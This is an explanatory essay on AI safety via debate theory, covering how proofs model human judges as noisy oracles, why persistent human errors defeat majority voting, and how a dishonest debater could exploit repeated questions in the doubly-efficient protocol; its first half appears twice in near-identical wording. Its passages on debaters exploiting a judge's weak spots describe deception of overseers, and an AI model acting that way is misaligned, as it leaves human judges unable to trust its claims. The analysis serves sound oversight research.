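# Noisy human judges in the theory of AI debate

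## How debate theory represents a human judge

AI safety via debate, or debate for short, is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks too large or too difficult for a person to check in full. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human decides which of them is right, and the winner gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Theorists in a small branch of computer science now write rules for debates and try to prove that the truthful side wins under those rules. Every such proof needs a mathematical model of the human judge. Real judges make mistakes and change their minds, so a proof's practical value depends a good deal on how closely the model resembles them.

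*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with code review. Debater A (Alice in many papers) writes a large change to a program. Debater B (Bob) claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. A traces through the function to defend the value. B disputes one step of the trace, a call to a software library, and says the library doesn't behave as A claims. A cites the library's documentation, and B replies that the production system runs a different version. The human then has to look up only one small fact, without reading the program. In the mathematics, the judge (or verifier) has little time, reads parts of the debate, may ask humans a few questions, and announces the winner.

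A proof that the right side wins also needs a definition of "right". Theorists define the correct answer as the result of a reference computation, M, which is a long procedure that includes questions to humans. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. M is the researcher's plan in plain English: search the literature, throw out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, then run the statistics. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgment, so each study produces a question for a human. M has T steps, and a full run can require up to T human answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) makes explicit the two assumptions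 behind this set-up, that a full run of M would give a safe answer and that it would take too many resources to carry out. Debate is meant to reach M's answer without a full run.

### The 2018 model

In the original game, both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In Irving and colleagues' example, the question is where to go on vacation. Debater A proposes Alaska, and debater B proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. A points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. B answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for one destination over the other is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints about beaches, seasons and flights, but the debate follows a single branch. If both sides play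 as well as possible, that branch is evidence about the whole tree, and the human only has to judge the end of the branch.

To prove theorems about debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm H that reads a statement and returns one bit, true or false. H must run in polynomial time, the usual mathematical meaning of "fast", so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. On its own, H can settle only questions that a fast algorithm can settle. If an AI may first show H a piece of evidence x, H can settle any problem in the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check, because the AI can present an x that makes H return true whenever one exists. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the first AI needs an x that makes H return true for every possible y. When the number of alternating moves may grow polynomially with the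 length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

Debate's extra power comes from narrowing a long simulation down to one step that the judge, H, can check. Debater A states the result after n steps and after n/2 steps. If the final result is false, at least one half contains a false step. Debater B says which half, A states the result at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until one step is left. For a simulation of a million steps, this takes about twenty rounds.

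The result idealizes the debaters as having unlimited computing power and the judges as being, in the paper's words, "limited but free of error". H may be far too weak to solve the problem, but it never misjudges a statement it can check. In the slides for a conference talk on their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put noisy human judgment first on their list of challenges for this model. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) still use an error-free, deterministic judge, in order to count how many bits of a debate it has to read. They conclude that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for every problem that an efficient debate can decide.

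Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018 that randomness inside the computation also causes problems. The halving trick works only if each step has one correct outcome. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest A can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the end result is very improbable, and B has no false step to point to. They left finding a natural protocol for this case as an open question.

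### Human judgment as an oracle

Debate theorists model the human judge as an oracle, which *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes as a "black-box" function with hidden inner workings. They use this model because nobody can write a person's judgment down as a formula, though anyone can ask the person questions. The classical theorems that let a weak verifier check a single powerful AI need the computation in explicit mathematical form, so they fail when it includes questions to an oracle, but two competing debaters can still make the check work.

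A deterministic oracle gives the same yes-or-no answer every time it receives the same question, so a debate that relies on one can be very short. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, by Brown-Cohen and Irving, describes the simplest protocol. A writes out a full run of M, including a predicted human answer to every question in it. B then points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks that step, asking a human at most one question however many steps M has. The debaters also consult the oracle, but they do so by predicting what a person would say, which a capable model can often do from its training. Only the judge's questions go to actual people, and only those count toward the human workload.

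A stochastic oracle answers yes to each question with a probability fixed for that question, and it draws independently each time the question is asked. If three quarters of qualified raters would say that a given caffeine study has a clear flaw, the oracle answers yes with probability 3/4. M is then random too, so two runs on the same input can end differently.

Because chance affects the outcome, the guarantees are stated as probabilities. Let A defend the answer yes and B the answer no. Completeness with value c means that if yes is correct, an honest A wins with probability at least c, whatever B does. Soundness with value s means that if no is correct and B plays honestly, A wins with probability at most s, whatever A does. The 2023 paper requires c to be above 1/2 and s below it, with a constant gap between them, so that repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome reduces the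 error. With a deterministic oracle, c is 1 and s is 0. The paper also drops one of the 2018 idealizations by limiting the honest debater to polynomial computing time, though the dishonest debater may still have unlimited power.

The verdict is measured against the correct answer, which the stochastic model defines by running M on the humans' own answer probabilities. The correct answer is yes if M outputs yes with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3. M does not decide inputs that fall between the two thresholds, and the theorems do not cover them.

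In this model, then, variation in human answers is part of what makes an answer true. The correct answer in the caffeine example is the 3/4 itself, and the remaining quarter of raters did not miss some further fact. An honest A has to report 3/4, and a judge who doubts the number samples raters to see whether it is about right, which is roughly how the stochastic protocol works. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) says that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments "as defining what is correct". A judge in such a model can be unsure and inconsistent, but there is no independent truth for the judge to get wrong. The paper contrasts this with its own model, in which a person reviews the claims of a single AI. Every statement there is true or false before anyone looks at it, and the person may make mistakes when checking it.

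### Fresh noise and persistent error

Outside the model, questions usually have a correct answer, and when they do, the kind of mistake people make matters a great deal.

Fresh noise is error that varies independently each time someone asks the same question. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* gives some idea of it. In that study, 65 examiners judged some of the same sets of writing samples twice, typically with about 70 other sets in between. They repeated their exact conclusion 68% of the time, came within one category of it 92% of the time, and went from one extreme of the scale to the other 1% of the time. Averaging repeated answers will remove these changes to the extent that they are independent.

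A persistent error is a wrong answer that recurs however often the question is asked. Reno, Nevada, is about 86 miles farther west than Los Angeles, but most people believe it lies to the east, because most of Nevada lies east of most of California. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, use this example to explain why a majority poll can fail, and suppose for illustration that 70% of people get it wrong. A single random respondent is then wrong with probability 0.70, the majority of three with probability 0.78, and the majority of eleven with probability 0.92. Repeating the question moves the majority verdict toward the most common answer, so a larger panel does worse here but would do better if 70% of answers were right.

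The 2/3 rule can also make a false answer count as correct, as the Reno question shows. If M's only instruction is to ask a person whether Reno is east of Los Angeles, M outputs yes with probability 0.70. This is above 2/3, so yes is the correct answer in the stochastic model. In a debate protocol with good completeness, the debater who says Reno is east will then reliably win, consistent with the theorem, even though Reno is west of Los Angeles.

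Theorists are aware of this and expect M to deal with it. According to Irving, M has to take enough samples to overcome noise and use different queries to avoid systematic error. For Reno, M could query the longitudes of the two cities. Irving adds, "This is a lot to ask of M!" I think such an M would be hard to write for a question less tidy than the Reno one.

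## How debate theory represents a human judge

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that are too large or too difficult for a person to check in full. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human decides which of them is right, and the winner gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and a small branch of theoretical computer science has since developed around it. Theorists write rules for a debate and try to prove that the truthful side wins under those rules. Every such proof needs a mathematical model of the human judge. Real judges make mistakes and change their minds, so a proof's practical value depends a good deal on how closely the model resembles them.

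*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with code review. Debater A (Alice in many papers) writes a large change to a program. Debater B (Bob) claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. A traces through the function to defend the value. B picks one step, a call to a software library, and denies that the library behaves as A says. A cites the library's documentation, and B replies that the production system runs a different version. The human now only has to look up one small fact and never has to read the program. In the mathematics, the judge (or verifier) has little time. It reads parts of the debate, may ask humans a few questions, and announces the winner.

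A proof that the right side wins also needs a definition of "right". Theorists define the correct answer as the result of a reference computation, M, which is a long procedure that includes questions to humans. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. M is the researcher's plan in plain English: search the literature, throw out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, then run the statistics. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgment, so a human must answer a question about each study. If M has T steps, a full run can require up to T human answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) states the two assumptions behind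 this set-up: a full run of M would give a safe answer, and a full run would take too many resources. The purpose of debate is to reach M's answer without a full run.

### The 2018 model

In the original game, both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. A proposes Alaska and B proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. A points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. B answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full comparison of the two destinations is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows a single branch. If both sides play as well as possible, that branch is evidence about the whole tree,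 and the human only has to judge the position at the end of the branch.

To prove theorems about debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm H that reads a statement and returns true or false. H must run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This is the usual mathematical meaning of "fast". On its own, H can settle only questions that a fast algorithm can settle. If an AI can first show H a piece of evidence x, the question becomes whether some x makes H return true. Questions of this form cover the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent can then reply with any y, the first AI needs an x that makes H return true for every possible y. When the number of alternating moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in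 PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

The extra power comes from narrowing a dispute about a long simulation to a single step that H can check. A states the result after n steps and after n/2 steps. If the final result is false, at least one of the two halves contains a false step. B chooses a half, A commits to a result at its midpoint, and they repeat the process on the smaller pieces. About twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one.

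The result relies on two idealizations: the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the judges are, in the paper's words, "limited but free of error". H may be far too weak to solve the problem, but it never misjudges a statement it can check. In slides for a conference talk on their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list noisy human judgment first among the challenges for this model. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) still uses an error-free, deterministic judge in order to count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. It shows that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for every problem that an efficient debate can decide.

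Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018 that randomness also causes problems inside the computation. The halving trick works only if each step has one correct outcome. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest A can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the end result is very improbable, and B cannot point to a false step. They left open the question of a natural protocol for this case.

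### Human judgment as an oracle

Theorists model the human judge as an oracle because nobody can write a person's judgment as a formula, but anyone can ask a person a question and read the answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes this oracle as a black-box function with hidden inner workings. The choice matters because the classical theorems that let a weak verifier check a single powerful AI need the computation in explicit mathematical form, so they fail when it includes questions to a black box. The verifier can still check such a computation with the help of two competing debaters.

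A deterministic oracle gives the same yes-or-no answer every time it receives the same question. With such an oracle, a debate can be very short. In the simplest protocol that Brown-Cohen and Irving describe in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, debater A writes out a full run of the computation M, including a predicted human answer to every question in it. Debater B then points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks that step by asking a human at most one question, however many steps M has. The debaters also consult the oracle, but they do so by predicting what a person would say, which a capable model can often do from its training. Only the judge's questions go to actual people, so only those count toward the human workload.

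A stochastic oracle answers yes to each question with a probability fixed for that question, and draws independently each time it is asked. If three quarters of qualified raters would say that a caffeine study has a clear flaw, the oracle answers yes with probability 3/4. M is then random too, so two runs on the same input can end differently.

The guarantees must therefore be probabilistic. Let A defend the answer yes and B the answer no. Completeness with value c means that if yes is correct, an honest A wins with probability at least c, whatever B does. Soundness with value s means that if no is correct and B plays honestly, A wins with probability at most s, whatever A does. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require c to be above 1/2 and s to be below 1/2, with a constant gap between them. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome then reduces the error. With a deterministic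 oracle, c is 1 and s is 0. They also drop one of the 2018 idealizations by limiting the honest debater to polynomial time, while the dishonest one may still have unlimited computing power.

Completeness and soundness both compare the verdict with the correct answer, which the stochastic model defines by running M on the humans' own answer probabilities. The correct answer is yes if M outputs yes with probability above 2/3, and no if that probability is below 1/3. If the probability falls between the two thresholds, the input has no correct answer and the theorems do not cover it.

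So in this model, variation in human answers is part of what makes an answer true. In the caffeine example, there is no further fact behind the 3/4 that the other quarter of raters missed. An honest A has to report 3/4, and a judge who doubts it samples raters to check that it is about right, which is roughly how the stochastic protocol works. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) says that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments "as defining what is correct". It contrasts them with its own model, in which a person reviews the claims of a single AI. In that model, every statement is true or false before anyone looks at it, and the person may carry out a check incorrectly. A judge in the debate analyses can be unsure and inconsistent, but cannot be wrong about an independent truth, because the model doesn't contain one.

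### Fresh noise and persistent error

Outside the model, questions usually have a correct answer, and then the kind of mistake people make matters a great deal.

Fresh noise is error that varies independently each time someone asks the same question. Expert opinions on handwriting give some idea of it. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, 65 examiners received some of the same sets of writing samples twice, typically with about 70 other sets in between. They repeated their exact conclusion 68% of the time, came within one category of it 92% of the time, and went from one extreme of the scale to the other 1% of the time. Asking again and averaging the answers will remove such changes to the extent that they are independent.

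Persistent error is a wrong answer that recurs however often anyone asks. Most people believe that Reno, Nevada, lies east of Los Angeles, because most of Nevada lies east of most of California, but Reno is some 86 miles farther west. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain how a majority poll can fail, and supposes for illustration that 70% of people get it wrong. A single random respondent is then wrong with probability 0.70, the majority of three with probability 0.78, and the majority of eleven with probability 0.92. A larger panel is more likely to return whichever answer is most common, so it would have been more accurate than a smaller one if 70% of people had been right.

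The Reno question also shows that the 2/3 rule can count a false answer as correct. Suppose that M's only instruction is to ask a person whether Reno is east of Los Angeles. M outputs yes with probability 0.70, which is above 2/3, so yes is the correct answer in the stochastic model. In a debate protocol with good completeness, the debater arguing for yes will then reliably win, as the theorem guarantees, even though Reno is actually west of Los Angeles.

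Theorists know this, and they expect M to deal with it. According to Irving, M has to take enough samples to see through noise, but it has to ask different questions to get around systematic error. In the Reno example, M could ask for the longitudes of the two cities. Irving adds, "This is a lot to ask of M!" For less tidy questions, it is often unclear which other question would help.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues raised a version of the problem called belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Their first suggested remedy was a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges, which works only if the judges have different prejudices.

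Their paper also contains a small demonstration of how debaters can exploit a judge's weak spots. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognize handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Two AI debaters, who could see the whole image, took turns revealing pixels in support of rival digits, and the liar had to declare the false digit in advance. Accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate. The errors with random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies in debates clustered on the digits 8 and 9, because this judge was easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the clustering is an artifact of the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. Still, the liar could look for the judge's weak spots because the judge was a fixed network and they did not change.

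### A checklist and a majority vote

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives two small example computations that can be used to quantify these ideas. In a checklist, M returns yes only if all T steps hold, as in a contract where every clause has to be right. In a majority vote, M returns yes if more than half of T pieces of evidence, such as published papers, support the claim.

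Suppose a checklist has 100 steps, all sound, and humans recognize a sound step 99% of the time, independently for each step. The probability that they judge all 100 correctly is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The basic worry about length is that a judge who is very accurate on each step can still be unreliable on the whole checklist.

Under the 2/3 rule, length changes which answer counts as correct. With up to 40 steps, M returns yes often enough for the sound claim to count as true. From 41 to 109 steps the claim has no correct answer, and from 110 steps on it counts as false. Taking the majority answer of three people at each step can avoid this, because it raises the reliability of a step from 99% to about 99.97%.

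| Length T of a sound checklist | M returns yes, one answer per step | Correct answer under the 2/3 rule | M returns yes, majority of three per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90.4% | yes | 99.7% |
| 40 | 66.9% | yes | 98.8% |
| 100 | 36.6% | none | 97.1% |
| 200 | 13.4% | no | 94.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | no | 74.2% |

The last column applies only if the judge's errors are independent each time a question is asked. If the 1% instead represents questions that people always get wrong, a checklist of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, and asking three times does not help.

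The single-AI protocol of Zhang and colleagues has the same problem. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Their lower bound on the chance that a true claim is accepted is a product over the rounds.

For a majority vote, the margin matters more than the length. Suppose that 66 of 99 papers support a claim and that humans misjudge each paper independently 1% of the time. Flipping the result would take a net loss of 17 supporting papers, which has a probability of less than one in a billion billion. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a net loss of one is enough, and M returns the wrong answer about 27% of the time. Li and colleagues use the 50-of-99 case as their example of an argument that nobody should trust to fuzzy human judgment.

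These percentages describe a full run of M, which debate is meant to avoid. In the simple protocol, B points to a single step, and the judge asks a human about only that step. If the noise is fresh and the error rate is 1% per question, that answer is wrong 1% of the time, whether the checklist has 100 steps or 10,000. If the error is persistent, length matters because B chooses the step. A longer checklist is more likely to contain a question that people always get wrong, and if B can find it, a sound claim loses every time.

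## A debate protocol for a judge whose answers vary at random

In the simple protocol, B names one step of a written-out run of M, and the judge checks that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works when human answers never vary, and then rebuild the protocol for a stochastic oracle. They call their approach doubly-efficient debate because the honest debater should need little more computing time than it takes to run M, and the judge should need far less.

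### Checking one step

The motivating example is a language model that drafts laws and contracts. Misplaced commas in such texts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But nobody can pay experts to read every draft the model writes during training. Debate should let a human judge each draft by reading a small, fixed number of its sentences, however long the draft is.

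For the proof, M is a program that writes one bit at each of its T steps. Some steps are ordinary calculation. At the others, M asks the oracle a question and writes 1 for yes or 0 for no. The transcript is the string of all T bits, and its last bit is M's output. A claims that this output is yes and writes down a string of T bits as the transcript. When B disputes a step, it lists the earlier bits that M reads there, so the judge can carry out the step and compare the result with A's bit. A wins if the two match.

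If M outputs yes, an honest A writes the true transcript, and any step B names passes the check. If M outputs no, A needs a transcript that ends in yes, and any such transcript contains at least one bit that doesn't follow from the bits before it. An honest B runs M, compares the true transcript with A's and names the first difference. B must name that exact step, because if A writes a wrong bit at step 40 and calculates correctly from there on, only step 40 fails the check.

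The judge reads only selected parts of the debate. The paper defines this as part of cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced to debate theory in 2020. Cross-examination also lets the judge and both debaters question separate copies of a debater that cannot see one another's answers. A developer can easily arrange this with language models by running several copies of the model, or by running one copy and deleting the earlier messages from its context.

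Without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the halving method from 2018. The judge still needs at most one human answer, but has to read all of M's memory at every midpoint that A states, so the judge's time grows with the amount of memory M uses. The judge would have to read a lot for a plan that keeps hundreds of studies in view.

### Probabilities instead of answers

A stochastic oracle breaks this protocol in two ways. Suppose three quarters of raters see a clear flaw in a caffeine study. An honest A writes "flawed", B names that step, and the judge asks one rater, who disagrees with A a quarter of the time. B can always pick the question that divides raters most, so an honest A loses far too often. A dishonest A can choose the random outcomes itself, a problem that Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018.

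The stochastic protocol therefore makes A report a probability for each step, and neither debater chooses the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a human answer as a draw in two stages, first picking a rater at random and then asking for that rater's judgment. They point out that developers already treat ratings this way when they train language models on human feedback.

The debate goes through M's steps in order. Each step is one round:

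1. A reports the probability that the step's result is yes, given the results so far.
2. A and B each supply a number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number. The protocol adds the two and drops the whole-number part of the sum.
3. If what remains is no larger than A's reported probability, the result of the step is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. B may stop the debate. An honest B does so if A's report is wrong.

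If B never stops the debate, the verdict is the result of the last step. If B stops it, the judge looks only at the report from that round and tests it against human answers.

In the caffeine review, M is the researcher's plan. A works through it and lists what a reader would need to check each step, such as the passage that led A to exclude a study. When A reaches the study with the disputed flaw, it reports 3/4. Suppose A then supplies 0.62 and B supplies 0.81. The sum is 1.43, and its fractional part, 0.43, is below 3/4, so the study counts as flawed and drops out of the review. If A had supplied 0.05, the fractional part would have been 0.86 and the study would have stayed in.

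If A knew B's number, it could choose the result, so the numbers come from separate copies. As long as one debater draws its number uniformly at random from the whole range, the remainder is also uniform over that range, whatever the other debater does, so an honest debater can keep the draw fair without its opponent's help.

The debate follows one random run of M. If A is honest, the draw in a second debate on the same question has a one-in-four chance of leaving the study in. Many steps involve no chance. For example, the plan ends with a random-effects model, which allows the effect of caffeine to differ between studies, and a meta-regression, which looks for features of the studies that explain the differences. The correct report for such a step is 0 or 1, and the judge can check it by redoing the calculation.

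How closely the judge's poll must agree with A's report depends on how strongly M reacts to small changes in human opinion, which the number K measures. M is K-Lipschitz if, whenever no answer probability moves by more than δ, the probability that M outputs yes moves by less than K times δ. The protocol sets a precision parameter m (the paper calls it d) to 150K, rounded up. If B stops the debate, the judge collects human answers to that round's question and calculates the share of yes answers. A wins if this share differs from A's report by less than 1/(4m), and B wins otherwise.

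When K is 1, m is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. A's report of 75% survives if between 74.83% and 75.17% of the answers are yes. With the constants in the proof, measuring a share this precisely takes about 20 million answers, all on one caffeine study.

The poll tests A's number directly, and tests whether the study is flawed only indirectly. If A reports that 75% of raters will see a flaw and only 60% do, A loses, even though most raters agree with A about the study.

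### What the theorem guarantees

By Theorem 6.2, the main result for stochastic oracles, any yes-or-no problem that a K-Lipschitz M decides in T steps has a debate protocol with cross-examination, with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. This means an honest A who defends a correct yes wins at least 60% of the time, and a dishonest A who defends an incorrect yes wins at most 40% of the time. The last row of the table lists the protocol's three resource requirements, alongside those of the deterministic protocols. S is the memory that M uses, and l is the length of a question in bits. All entries omit constant factors.

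| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human answers for the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic oracle, halving | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Deterministic oracle, cross-examination | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Stochastic oracle, cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The length T doesn't appear in the last column, so if M gets longer while K stays the same, the number of human answers doesn't change. The judge's time grows with T, but only because the judge has to find the right step in a longer transcript, and the address of one step among T takes log T bits.

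If the honest side has a 60% chance of winning each debate, taking the majority verdict of about 135 independent debates brings the chance of a wrong result below 1%. For training, it matters that honesty is the better strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of a zero-sum game, in which the honest side has an efficient strategy with an expected payoff of at least 3/5 against every opponent. They propose training two models on this game by self-play. After training, the models continue to debate without any humans, and the user trusts A's output as long as B doesn't stop the debate.

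The theorem also extends to problems where nobody supplies the plan. The researcher might ask only whether caffeine helps students learn, and leave A to propose a plan, justify it step by step and carry it out. Complexity theorists call the plan and its justification together a witness, meaning evidence that a fast procedure can check. M becomes the instruction to check that every step of the justification is clearly correct and then execute the plan. The probabilities and the resources required stay the same, provided that an honest A has a good witness. If the claim is false, A wins at most 40% of the time, whichever witness it chooses.

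This extension works only if a human with enough patience could verify A's whole argument by reading it. An AI may reach a correct conclusion by a computation that has no readable justification of manageable length, and the theorem gives it no way to defend such a conclusion.

### Why length drops out of the error

Small errors could add up in a debate with a hundred or a million reports. The proof deals differently with two sources of error: misreports too small for B to challenge, and bad luck in sampling.

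Against a dishonest A, an honest B estimates the correct probability at every step and stops the debate if A's report differs from that estimate by 1/(2m) or more. B's estimate and the judge's poll are both slightly off, so there is a gray zone. The table gives the three cases, with the sizes for K = 1 in percentage points.

| Error in A's report | For K = 1 | What an honest B does | What follows |
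| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 3/(8m) | Below 0.25 | Lets it pass, except with probability below 1/(50T) | The debate goes on with a slightly wrong probability |
| From 3/(8m) to 3/(4m) | 0.25 to 0.5 | May stop or not | If B stops, B wins with probability of at least 98%. If not, the debate goes on with a slightly wrong probability |
| 3/(4m) or more | 0.5 or more | Stops, except with probability below 1/(50T) | B wins with probability of at least 98% |

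A therefore nearly always loses if it tells a big lie at any step. Small lies, each less than 1/m, can get through, and A can tell one at every step. If they all get through, the debate has the same outcome probabilities as a run of M with an oracle whose answer probabilities are all within 1/m of the true ones. By the definition of K, the small lies together then change the probability that M outputs yes by less than K/m. Since m is at least 150K, this is at most 1/150, or about 0.7 percentage points.

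All of this depends on the condition on K. Suppose that the judge and B kept the tolerances for K = 1, but M asked 1,000 questions and output yes if any answer was yes. If every rater would answer no to every question, M should never output yes. A could raise the probability of a yes output to about 86% by reporting 0.2% instead of 0 at each question. The error formula does not include length because K already accounts for its effect, and for the most sensitive procedures K is as large as T.

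Sampling error, however, can put a debater's estimate well outside the permitted range. Honest debaters estimate each probability by drawing answers from the oracle, which in practice means simulating human raters. They draw enough answers at each step to keep the chance of a bad estimate below 1/(50T), so the chance of any bad estimate over T steps is at most 1/50. This takes 192m² ln(100T) answers per step. For K = 1, that is about 40 million simulated answers when M has 100 steps, and about 80 million when it has a million steps. The judge needs about 20 million real answers in both cases, because the judge tests only one step.

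A dishonest B can also let the debate run, see that the results favor A, and stop just before the end in the hope of a misleading poll. If A's report in that round is within 1/(8m) of the truth, as an honest A's almost always is, the poll goes against A with probability at most 1/50. The proof accounts for this error by comparing the debate with a slightly worse version of M, which turns a yes into a no with probability 1/50. This version outputs yes with probability at most 49/50, so stopping early can't bring A's chances below the bound.

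Brown-Cohen and colleagues then combine these errors into two bounds, neither of which depends on T. For a correct yes, M outputs yes with probability above 2/3. Subtracting 1/150 from 2/3 and multiplying twice by 49/50 leaves 63.4%, which is above the promised 60%. For an incorrect yes, M outputs yes with probability below 1/3. Adding 1/150 for the small lies, 1/25 for big lies that go unpunished and 1/50 for B's mistaken stops raises that limit to 2/5.

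Most of the 40% comes from M, which may give the wrong answer in one run in three and so help a dishonest A win. The debate adds less than seven percentage points to that. A more decisive M would make the debate more reliable. If M returned the correct yes 99% of the time, the same calculation would give an honest A at least a 94% chance of winning.

### How well the debaters must know the raters

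The proof assumes that the debaters can consult the oracle as often as they like, so in practice their predictions of human answers have to be very accurate. For K = 1, an honest A has to report the share of raters who would say yes, and the reported share has to be within 1/1200 (less than a tenth of a percentage point) of the true one.

Simulating more raters reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a biased simulation. Suppose A expects 75% of raters to see a flaw and the true share is 74%. The error is one percentage point, six times the judge's tolerance. If B stops the debate at that step, A almost certainly loses, even though its claim is true and it reported its honest view.

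A longer run of M contains more such steps, and B needs to find only one. If A mispredicts the raters by a full point on one question in a thousand, a review with 2,000 human questions has an 86% chance of containing at least one bad prediction. In self-play, A and B are often the same model and may share the misprediction, and then B has no particular reason to stop at that step. The theorem can't rely on this, because it must guarantee that an honest A does well against every B.

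Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how much AI systems know about human judgment. They leave open whether debaters could succeed with an oracle that is only approximately correct, and what happens if the judge's own oracle answers some questions incorrectly.

### When M asks the same question twice

The step from small lies to "a different oracle" relies on the unstated assumption that A always reports the same probability for the same question. An oracle has a single answer probability for each question. But A makes a new report at every step, after seeing the debate so far, and no rule prevents it from changing its reported probability when a question repeats.

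The written proof works backward from the last step. At each step, it takes an oracle that describes the rest of the debate and changes one entry, setting the current question's probability to the one A has just reported. If M asks the same question again later, this change overwrites A's later report. The proof also uses the same oracle for the rest of the debate whether the current answer is yes or no, although A may report differently in the two cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss neither complication. Their argument holds if M can ask each question at only one point across all its possible runs.

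A could exploit repeated questions by making its lie about the second answer depend on the first. For example, suppose that M asks a question twice and outputs yes if the two answers differ, and that raters split evenly on the question. M then outputs yes half of the time. If the oracle instead answers yes 51% of the time, the answers differ in 49.98% of runs, so a shift of one percentage point has almost no effect. Now let A report 50% for the first answer, then 49% for the second if the first was yes and 51% if it was no. The answers differ in 51% of runs, so A moves the result by a full percentage point even though each of its reports is off by at most one point.

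This breaks the guarantee on a large scale. Suppose M asks the question in a million such pairs and outputs yes if the number of differing pairs exceeds a cutoff, chosen so that M outputs yes slightly less than a third of the time. The correct answer is then no. For this M, K is about 16, which makes m about 2,450, and an honest B allows errors of up to about 0.015 percentage points. By shifting the second report in every pair by that much, A raises the probability of a final yes from 33% to about 45%. Subtracting two percentage points for the chance that B stops the debate by mistake, A still wins 43% of the time, more than the 40% the theorem allows.

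This M is artificial, and nobody would design a literature review that way. But repeated questions are normal, because an M that samples several raters to overcome noise asks each of them the same thing. When M takes the majority of their answers, A gains nothing by pushing the reports in different directions. Its best option is to push them all in the same direction, and a single shifted oracle already covers that case.

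One repair is cross-examination, in which the report would have to come from a copy of A that sees only the question and not the earlier debate, so A couldn't adjust its number to previous answers. Another is to make every question unique by including in it everything that has happened so far.

The computer-checked version of the theorem seems to take the second route. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized Theorem 6.2 mainly to learn Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) includes the central part of the code. At every step, the functions for A, B and the judge receive the complete transcript so far. If the judge passes that transcript to the oracle as the question, as it appears to in the code, no question can recur, because the transcript grows at each step and the transcripts of two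 diverging runs differ in at least one bit.

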